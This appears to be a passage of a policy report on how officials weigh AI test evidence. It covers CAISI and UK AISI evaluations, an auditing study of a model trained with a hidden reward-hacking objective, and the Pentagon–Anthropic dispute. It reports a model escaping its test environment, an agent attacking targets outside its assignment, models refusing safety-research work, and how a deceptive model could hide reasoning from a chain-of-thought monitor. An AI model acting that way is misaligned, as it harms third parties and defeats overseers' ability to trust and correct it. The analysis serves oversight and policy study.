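The worked example about delegation depended on how often a test catches a misaligned model. Officials will use that rate only if they care how good a test is. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) found that American local officials mostly didn't care how good the evidence was when they judged ordinary policy research. In November 2025, 1,713 officials compared pairs of invented evaluations of programs in housing, criminal justice and employee wellbeing, and said which program, if either, they would recommend. Spohn and colleagues varied 15 features of the evaluations at random to estimate how much each one mattered.

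| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 |
| Favorable political conditions instead of unfavorable | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 |

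The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. A randomized experiment can show whether a program caused an improvement, while a focus group only records what some people thought of it, yet officials gave a large effect the same weight whether it was reported from an experiment or a focus group. They also rated evaluations that reported large effects as more rigorous, by about a third of a standard deviation, when nothing else had changed. The pattern was the same for recommending a pilot as for recommending full implementation, so it doesn't just reflect a willingness to try things out.

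In AI testing, the equivalent of a large effect is a very high score, such as when a model never misbehaves in a test that tempts it to. If officials treat AI evidence in the same way, such a score will make the test seem better than it is. But only 0.7% of the officials who received the survey answered it. Most respondents were staff or lower-level managers, only 2.5% held elected office, and none had an adviser to explain what a focus group can't show.

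Brazilian mayors gave more weight to the quality of research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programs in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for large studies and changed their beliefs more after reading them, though probably less than a statistician would have. About a quarter did not change their beliefs at all. The officials showed little sign of confirmation bias, perhaps because early childhood programs divided them less than private schools divide Danish councilors.

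It may also have helped that Hjort and colleagues told the mayors only each study's size and location, while the American officials had to find the method among 15 features. If that explains the difference, an official would be more likely to use a catch rate from a one-page summary than one from deep inside a long report.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap policy with good evidence behind it. About 38% of those invited attended. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited mayors' towns were sending such letters, and a mayor's attendance made their town 10 percentage points more likely to do so. The average effect across all invited mayors was only about 4 points, because most did not attend.

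This is the best evidence here that a briefing can change what a government does. The mayors had an easy task, however, because the studies agreed with each other, the letters cost little, and nobody was telling them that a rival town would win if they took time to consider the evidence. Officials judging evidence for pausing an AI project would usually have none of these advantages.

### Decision aids

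Officials may accept a number without grasping its size. Toma and Bell (*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, 2022) asked 191 American federal employees, mostly in senior positions, for the highest cost at which they would fund various hypothetical programs. The descriptions varied how many people a program reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it had improved the final outcome or only a step toward it. Multiplying these features gives the total benefit in person-years, and the best version of each program had 1,000 times the benefit of the worst.

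Toma and Bell estimated an elasticity of 0.33, meaning that the price officials would pay for a program rose roughly as its benefit to the power of 0.33. They would therefore pay about 10 times as much for a version with 1,000 times the benefit, whereas an official who valued programs in proportion to their benefit would pay 1,000 times as much. In a sample of 500 ordinary Americans, the elasticity was 0.21, so they would pay only about four times as much. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* describes the result for officials as a 33% rise in value when impact doubles, but an elasticity of 0.33 implies a 26% rise.

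The officials' original answers came at least partly from difficulty with the numbers, because two simple aids changed those answers without adding any facts about a program. One aid showed officials a better and a worse version of the same program side by side. This raised the elasticity by 0.26, and officials would then pay about 60 times as much for the best version as for the worst. The other aid was a calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person helped. It raised the elasticity by 0.20, and officials would then pay about 40 times as much for the best version. Officials may also have good reasons, such as a limited budget, not to value programs in exact proportion to their benefit.

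The evidence is less clear on whether experience helps. Toma and Bell report that officials with more practical experience of such decisions responded more to a program's impact, but a World Bank article about the study, *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, says that self-reported experience with evaluation made no difference. The two accounts may be describing different measures.

Both aids would be easy to adapt to AI. An official could see a new model's results beside those of its predecessor, with the same tests in the same order. A calculator could combine a test's catch rate and false alarm rate with the risk before testing and show the risk that remains after a clean result. But Toma and Bell gave their officials the true figures for each program, and nobody knows the true catch rate for a frontier model. If the calculator used 95% when the true rate was 60%, it would understate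 the remaining risk.

### Choosing between advisers in a debate

An official whose advisers disagree faces Goldman's novice/expert problem. AI researchers have run experiments on this problem because people may have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In these experiments, two debaters, often AI models, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. For comparison, other judges hear a single adviser, who in the usual design argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half.

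In an experiment Khan and colleagues published in 2024, judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while debaters could read the stories and quote from them. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), when judges in that experiment heard from a single adviser instead, they agreed more often with more capable advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

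Later experiments mostly agree that relying on a single adviser is dangerous, though debate helped less in them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about Covid-19. Among those whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard one adviser. It fell furthest, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the adviser contradicted their initial judgment. Those judgments were mostly right, so an adviser who contradicted them was usually wrong, and people gave in too often.

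*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also recorded what judges believed beforehand, to separate the effect of a debate from what they already knew. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Even after a debate, the judges were wrong about two times in five. If they were choosing between two answers, they could have gone from 41% to 50% just by dropping their first opinion and guessing. Weaker AI models did not benefit in the same way, so an official can't assume that one would make a good substitute judge.

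*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that neither judges' confidence nor their self-reported expertise was associated with more accurate judgments.

Officials should avoid relying on one persuasive adviser. Opposing advisers are most useful when one of them can point to something the official can check, such as a line in a story. Disputes about future systems seldom involve evidence that can be checked so directly.

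### A model with a planted objective

A 2025 exercise at Anthropic compared investigators with different access to a model, whereas the judge in a debate learns only what the debaters choose to mention. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe how they gave the model a secret aim. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. One was a preference for recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

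Four teams of researchers who didn't know about this training looked for problems with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

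Access probably mattered, but four teams are too few to prove it. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The training data may also have been unusually helpful, because it contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. If a flaw developed by accident, the training data might not contain documents describing it.

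The teams also investigated only one model, and it was flawed. The exercise therefore gives no estimate of how often they would have mistaken a sound model for a flawed one, which officials would need to know too.

### Training, aids and access compared

Officials need to know what a test result means, what risk remains after it, and whether that risk is acceptable. Training helps mainly with understanding the result. In the British and World Bank study by Banuri and colleagues, economists read tables better than non-economists did, but they may have been better with numbers before they studied economics, since the study didn't assign anyone to that training. Toma and Bell cite a trial by Mehmood and colleagues in which a course in econometrics, the statistics of economic data, increased bureaucrats' demand for evidence. That is useful, but it doesn't mean the bureaucrats judged evidence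 better.

Decision aids help officials work out the remaining risk, and they are quicker to introduce than a course. Access improves the evidence itself. In the earlier worked example, if access to the weights and training data raised the share of misaligned models that testers caught from 60% to 90%, the risk after a clean result would fall from 10% to 2.7%. A course or a calculator could not reduce that risk if testers still caught only 60%.

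Technical training, good access for testers, and clear summaries of test results could all help an official, but they aren't interchangeable. A minister with no technical training might do well if testers had good access and gave a clear, honest summary of their results. A highly trained minister whose testers could only send the model messages might know exactly which question to ask but have nobody who could answer it. Even with all three, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

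Each kind of study also leaves out something important. Baekgaard's and Banuri's experiments tested large samples of real officials, but the evidence was invented and the officials faced no consequences for misreading it. Only the experiment with reminder letters recorded what governments later did. The debate experiments included rival advisers, but mostly used members of the public as judges. The Anthropic exercise used a real model, but its investigators were specialists and no official had to act on what they found.

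None of these studies measured an official deciding what to do with a real frontier model, and such a study would be very hard to run. Experimenters can mark an answer about school satisfaction because they know the percentages, but nobody knows the correct answer to whether a frontier model is aligned, particularly if it can recognize a test and behave differently. A decision to release a model could look correct for years before turning out to be wrong, or look reckless but turn out to be harmless. A real decision would also involve secret intelligence, political pressure and staff the official had known for months, and an experimenter could reproduce little of that.

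A more practical experiment would give officials test reports on models with planted flaws and on comparable sound models, and ask which models they would stop. Researchers could randomly assign some officials to a short course, some to a calculator and some to reports from testers with full access. Suppose officials decide correctly 60% of the time without help and 75% of the time with one kind of help. If each official judged one model, the experiment would need about 150 officials per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Far fewer people than that will ever command a frontier project, so either most participants would have to be more junior or each would have to judge several models. The results would still apply most directly to flaws that researchers already know how to plant.

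## Government evaluators of AI models since 2025

Researchers have not yet run an experiment on how officials judge a real frontier model, but some governments employ specialists who test these models and advise officials. The two most prominent groups are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small center in the US Commerce Department. Companies give both access voluntarily, and neither can legally block a release. The British institute has much more money, publishes more, and looks for misalignment as well as dangerous abilities.

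### The American center

The Biden administration set up the American center as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the center, said CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the fall of 2026, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

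In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier agreements that it had renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do even where it would normally refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted a description of the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

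The center mostly tests whether models can help with hacking and with biological or nuclear weapons (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). It also worked with the company Scale AI on a 600-question chemistry test in which the answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models answered most of the questions even when they recognized the possible misuse.

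In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: the adoption of AI in the American economy, its adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Alignment is not among them. The administration used the word in a different sense in Trump's AI Action Plan, which told CAISI to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

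CAISI employs people who could test alignment in the usual sense. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. He and his colleagues may well run such tests privately, but no public CAISI report assesses whether a particular frontier model is aligned.

### A test of hacking ability

The joint July 2026 report *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* illustrates what the evaluators can measure. Testers told Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

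K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the most capable models. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, so K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had nobody defending it. In another test, which used 41 real flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

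These figures measure how far a model gets when told to attack, but not what it would do without that instruction. A model that is worse at hacking but more willing to go beyond its instructions could cause more trouble than a better one that stays within them. In August, K3 escaped from a testing environment and got onto the open internet, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. K3's middling scores in July gave no indication of how likely that was.

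### Lost directors and missing reports

CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year. A two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund added $5 million in 2026, for a total of about $15 million.

The center lost two directors that year. Collin Burns, who had done alignment research at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, lasted four days in April. Transformer reported that the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. But a Commerce official quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) said the department decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

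His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited reports that the White House had pushed him out too, but a Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by early November. Even the political appointees in Lewis's study of federal programs, who scored worse than career managers, stayed for 20 months on average.

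In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

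During the pause, the Kimi K3 report still came out in July, and Scale published the chemistry test in October. But for American models, the public now depends heavily on what developers choose to share. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, for example, says that CAISI researchers tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That may be what CAISI thought, but outsiders can't read its report to see how many attacks it tried or which ones worked.

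### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order that prompted the pause gave an intelligence agency, not CAISI, the final say on which models have advanced hacking abilities. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
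2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which use their early access to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.
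5. The developer decides when to release the model to everyone else. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or advance approval.

A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is still much longer than the three days that Apollo Research had for GPT-6 Astra. The signed order also added the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, to the list of agencies to consult, but did not give it the power to decide.

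The order requires tests of cyber capability but not of alignment. Hacking ability matters for alignment because a misaligned model can do less damage if it can't break into anything. But if two models both reached step 28 of the simulated attack when told to attack, the classified tests would put them in the same category even if one of them also attacked outside targets in 12% of ordinary tasks. The order also covers only the period before release, so it doesn't require any check on a developer's internal use of a model, which begins earlier.

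The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, so it is a reasonable choice to judge the hacking abilities of AI models. CISA is in a weaker position. The Brennan Center points out that the agency has lost a third of its workforce under this administration, which also pushed out almost every career official in a top job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

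Outsiders can't check the rest of the process either. In August, the White House decided to keep the finished framework secret, including the companies it covers, its criteria and the names of the trusted partners. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that publishing some of the tests could help attackers, but sees no such justification for hiding the definition of a covered model. He also asks how the public can know that an approved model has no serious misalignment, and the framework provides no way to tell.

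The process is officially voluntary, but developers may find it hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that if most companies take part, participation could become the expected standard, and companies that stay out could face informal pressure. Within weeks, in late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models, but it complied.

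### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

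Unlike the June order, the accord covers alignment and applies from the training stage onward, but it leaves testing to the companies and the auditors they choose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that developers can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using its services, and that the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they keep their promises.

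The auditors also have a narrower task than "independent" might suggest, which is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Suppose a developer has a second model read Astra's chain of thought and flag signs of deception. If the second model reads every transcript and staff follow up every flag, an auditor could truthfully report that the system is operating as intended, even if Astra is hiding its reasoning. A good auditor would plant deceptive transcripts to see how many the monitor caught, which the accord permits but doesn't require.

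Even expert auditors may find it increasingly difficult to judge alignment problems. Nat Purser, whose organization wants mandatory audits of all frontier developers, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

The reports go to a committee of directors. The four layers don't require anyone to send them to a government evaluator or official, so a good audit could improve a company's decisions without the government learning anything from it. Logan Koepke, of the nonprofit Upturn, asked AP what government testing is for if companies are supposed to test themselves and hire outsiders to check. One answer is that auditors and government evaluators both depend on the developer for access, but the developer probably also pays the auditor. The government evaluator's greater independence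 is an advantage only if someone acts on its findings.

### Britain's institute

The British institute also has no regulatory powers, but it has more resources of almost every kind. AP puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's regular $10 million, and Transformer puts it at almost six times the $15 million that includes the loan. Both estimates work out to roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

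| | American center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | about $80–90 million |
| Staff | small | more than three times as many |
| Access to models | voluntary, often with safeguards removed | voluntary, sometimes with safeguards removed |
| Publication | mostly paused since June 2026 | continuing |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the safety reports for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | none | several |

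Developers write those safety reports and can leave things out, so the last row is a rough measure. CAISI may have found problems that it or the developer kept classified. But the contrast is odd, because the United States is home to the companies and could presumably get more access than Britain if it tried.

Much of UK AISI's published work also concerns hacking. AISI measures particular skills with short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and uses simulated networks like the one in the K3 test to see whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. It has published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download.

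Its most informative alignment result is probably the one on Astra, which attacked targets outside its assignment in 12% of runs, but in only 0.4% when its instructions ruled out the internet. This counts as an alignment evaluation because only the instructions changed between the two sets of runs, so the difference reflects Astra's tendency to attack such targets rather than its ability to. The testers also had to examine the steps Astra took, since a run could succeed at the assigned task and still include an attack on an outside target. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, similarly told AP that a tester who checked only whether a model had booked a flight would miss a huge mistake made along the way.

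An official could use these numbers to estimate the risk across many tasks. If a company gives Astra 20 tasks of this kind and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one attack outside the assignment is 92% without the explicit rule and about 8% with it. A sensible official would therefore want every such task to include the rule, but would not rely on it alone. Because there were only two cases in 500 runs, the true rate under the rule could be as high as 1.4%, which would raise the chance over 20 tasks to about 25%. These estimates also apply only to temptations like the one the testers set up.

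In an earlier study, UK AISI also tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. An official who asked only about sabotage would have heard good news, even though a model that refuses to help with safety research is also not doing what its developers intend.

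UK AISI has money and skilled staff, but Claude Mythos 5 still affected real people and organizations during a hacking exercise the institute ran. Evaluators can cause accidents when they test dangerous models, and a poorly funded center that tried to copy the British work quickly might cause more.

### Findings that changed a developer's decision

Government testers have changed how developers protect their products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic said it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them. These findings were useful but concerned attacks by people, and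 a developer has little reason to dispute a flaw that it can reproduce and fix in a day.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case involving a release. OpenAI launched the model widely on July 9, after CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this and said that companies alone decide when to release their models. Transformer adds that CAISI was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model. The tests may have reassured officials who had already decided what they wanted, or they may have changed some minds, but no public record shows which.

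CAISI had even less influence when the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. The models returned with new safeguards after weeks of negotiation, according to Johnson, and CAISI's tests did help show that the fix worked.

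All of these cases were about misuse or hacking ability. No government finding about alignment is publicly known to have made a developer stop, delay or withdraw a model. The closest case was in September, when Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment but kept its models on sale. It cited recent incidents, including UK AISI's exercise with Mythos 5.

There is no known case of an official receiving worrying alignment evidence from a state evaluator, understanding it and acting on it. This doesn't prove that government evaluators are bad at judging alignment, since developers may find most problems first, or confidentiality agreements may hide some decisions.

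### Closer to the White House

In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. The others in charge are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, as Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* explains. None of the four is from CAISSI.

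The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how the government should respond, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It will also review how companies report AI incidents. Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high". An official whose first concern is that risk will probably want stronger evidence before agreeing to a delay than one whose first concern is misalignment.

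AP reported in November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two former officials who asked not to be named, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Critics told AP that the center might now alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry, and that politics could influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret and at the executive's discretion. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar discretion when it withheld its higher estimate of deaths from a reactor accident. An informal arrangement makes it easier to withhold or alter findings, because it leaves less of a record of what the testers found and who asked them to change it.

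Other people see a chance for CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps funding. The Fable 5 decision gives this view some support. CAISI had capable staff who had apparently tested the model, but the people who made the decision gave them little attention. An evaluator who can speak to decision-makers in person has a better chance of explaining what a test result means than one whose report must first pass through NIST and the Commerce Department.

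Britain's experience suggests that an evaluator can be close to political leaders and remain willing to criticize developers. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025. It still publishes results that embarrass developers. CAISI is moving closer to the White House without a permanent director. Officials had already told it to stop most of its public reports, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if its findings changed.

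The extra money hadn't arrived by November either. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the center's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. The center's budget would still be about a quarter of its British counterpart's, but a president would find the center harder to sideline.

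## Government as customer, coercer and possible owner of AI companies

Government testers can only advise, but other officials have stronger ways to influence a developer. They can refuse to buy its models, threaten it with emergency powers, take shares in it or ask it to stop a line of research. American officials tried or discussed all of these in 2026. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case, because the resulting lawsuits made many emails and memos public.

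### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic before the dispute began. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than a commercial customer's and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

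These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a claim that officials could ask specialists to test.

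In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He argued that a supplier that forbids lawful uses has a veto over military operations, and that this power belongs to the president and the public rather than "unelected tech executives". Supporters of a central project make much the same argument about superintelligence.

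Officials also had practical worries. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Commanders would not want to wait for a supplier's permission during a battle. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identify the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's questions made him doubt whether the software would keep working, though Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

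Hegseth's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but a weaker reason to force Anthropic to change its terms. The argument also doesn't address reliability, because whether a president has the right to order an autonomous strike doesn't affect how well Claude can tell a soldier from a civilian.

### An ultimatum and a ban

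Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, the emergency law on government orders, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

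As Lin later pointed out, the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. As for the remark about other suppliers, a supplier's silence is poor evidence that its model is fit to control weapons, because a company that wants a contract has little reason to volunteer that its model is too unreliable for the job.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*.

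The formal designation followed on March 3. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the announcements. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

The military meanwhile kept using Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) cites a report that Claude helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of an operation. Officials may have had no replacement ready, but it is hard to believe they would have relied on Claude for this if they had seriously expected sabotage.

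### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures, calling it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that financial harm to one company mattered less than the harm of having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

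In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once it was installed, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticized it in the press. MeriTalk reports that the ruling also covered eight other agencies' decisions to drop Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

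The appeals court upheld the other designation by a 2–1 vote on September 25 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

| | California court, August | D.C. appeals court, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | military procurement law of 2010 | supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Risk covered | sabotage or subversion by an adversary | manipulation of a product by any person |
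| Bad motive needed | yes | no |
| Why officials acted | to punish criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | designation struck down | designation upheld |

The appeals judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the older law, so they and Lin disagree mainly about why officials acted. Lin had the better evidence on this. Government lawyers had told her that, whatever rights the contract gave the military, the Pentagon would worry about Anthropic secretly altering Claude. If so, accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

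Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. Bot Mutiny quotes her view that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favor, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It also let him ban Claude outright without examining how each contractor used it. Courts that defer to officials in this way are unlikely to correct the officials' technical mistakes.

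The Pentagon has not changed its position. After Lin ruled against the Pentagon, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was right, because her rulings didn't affect the second designation. He had said in June that the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude with other companies' models. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

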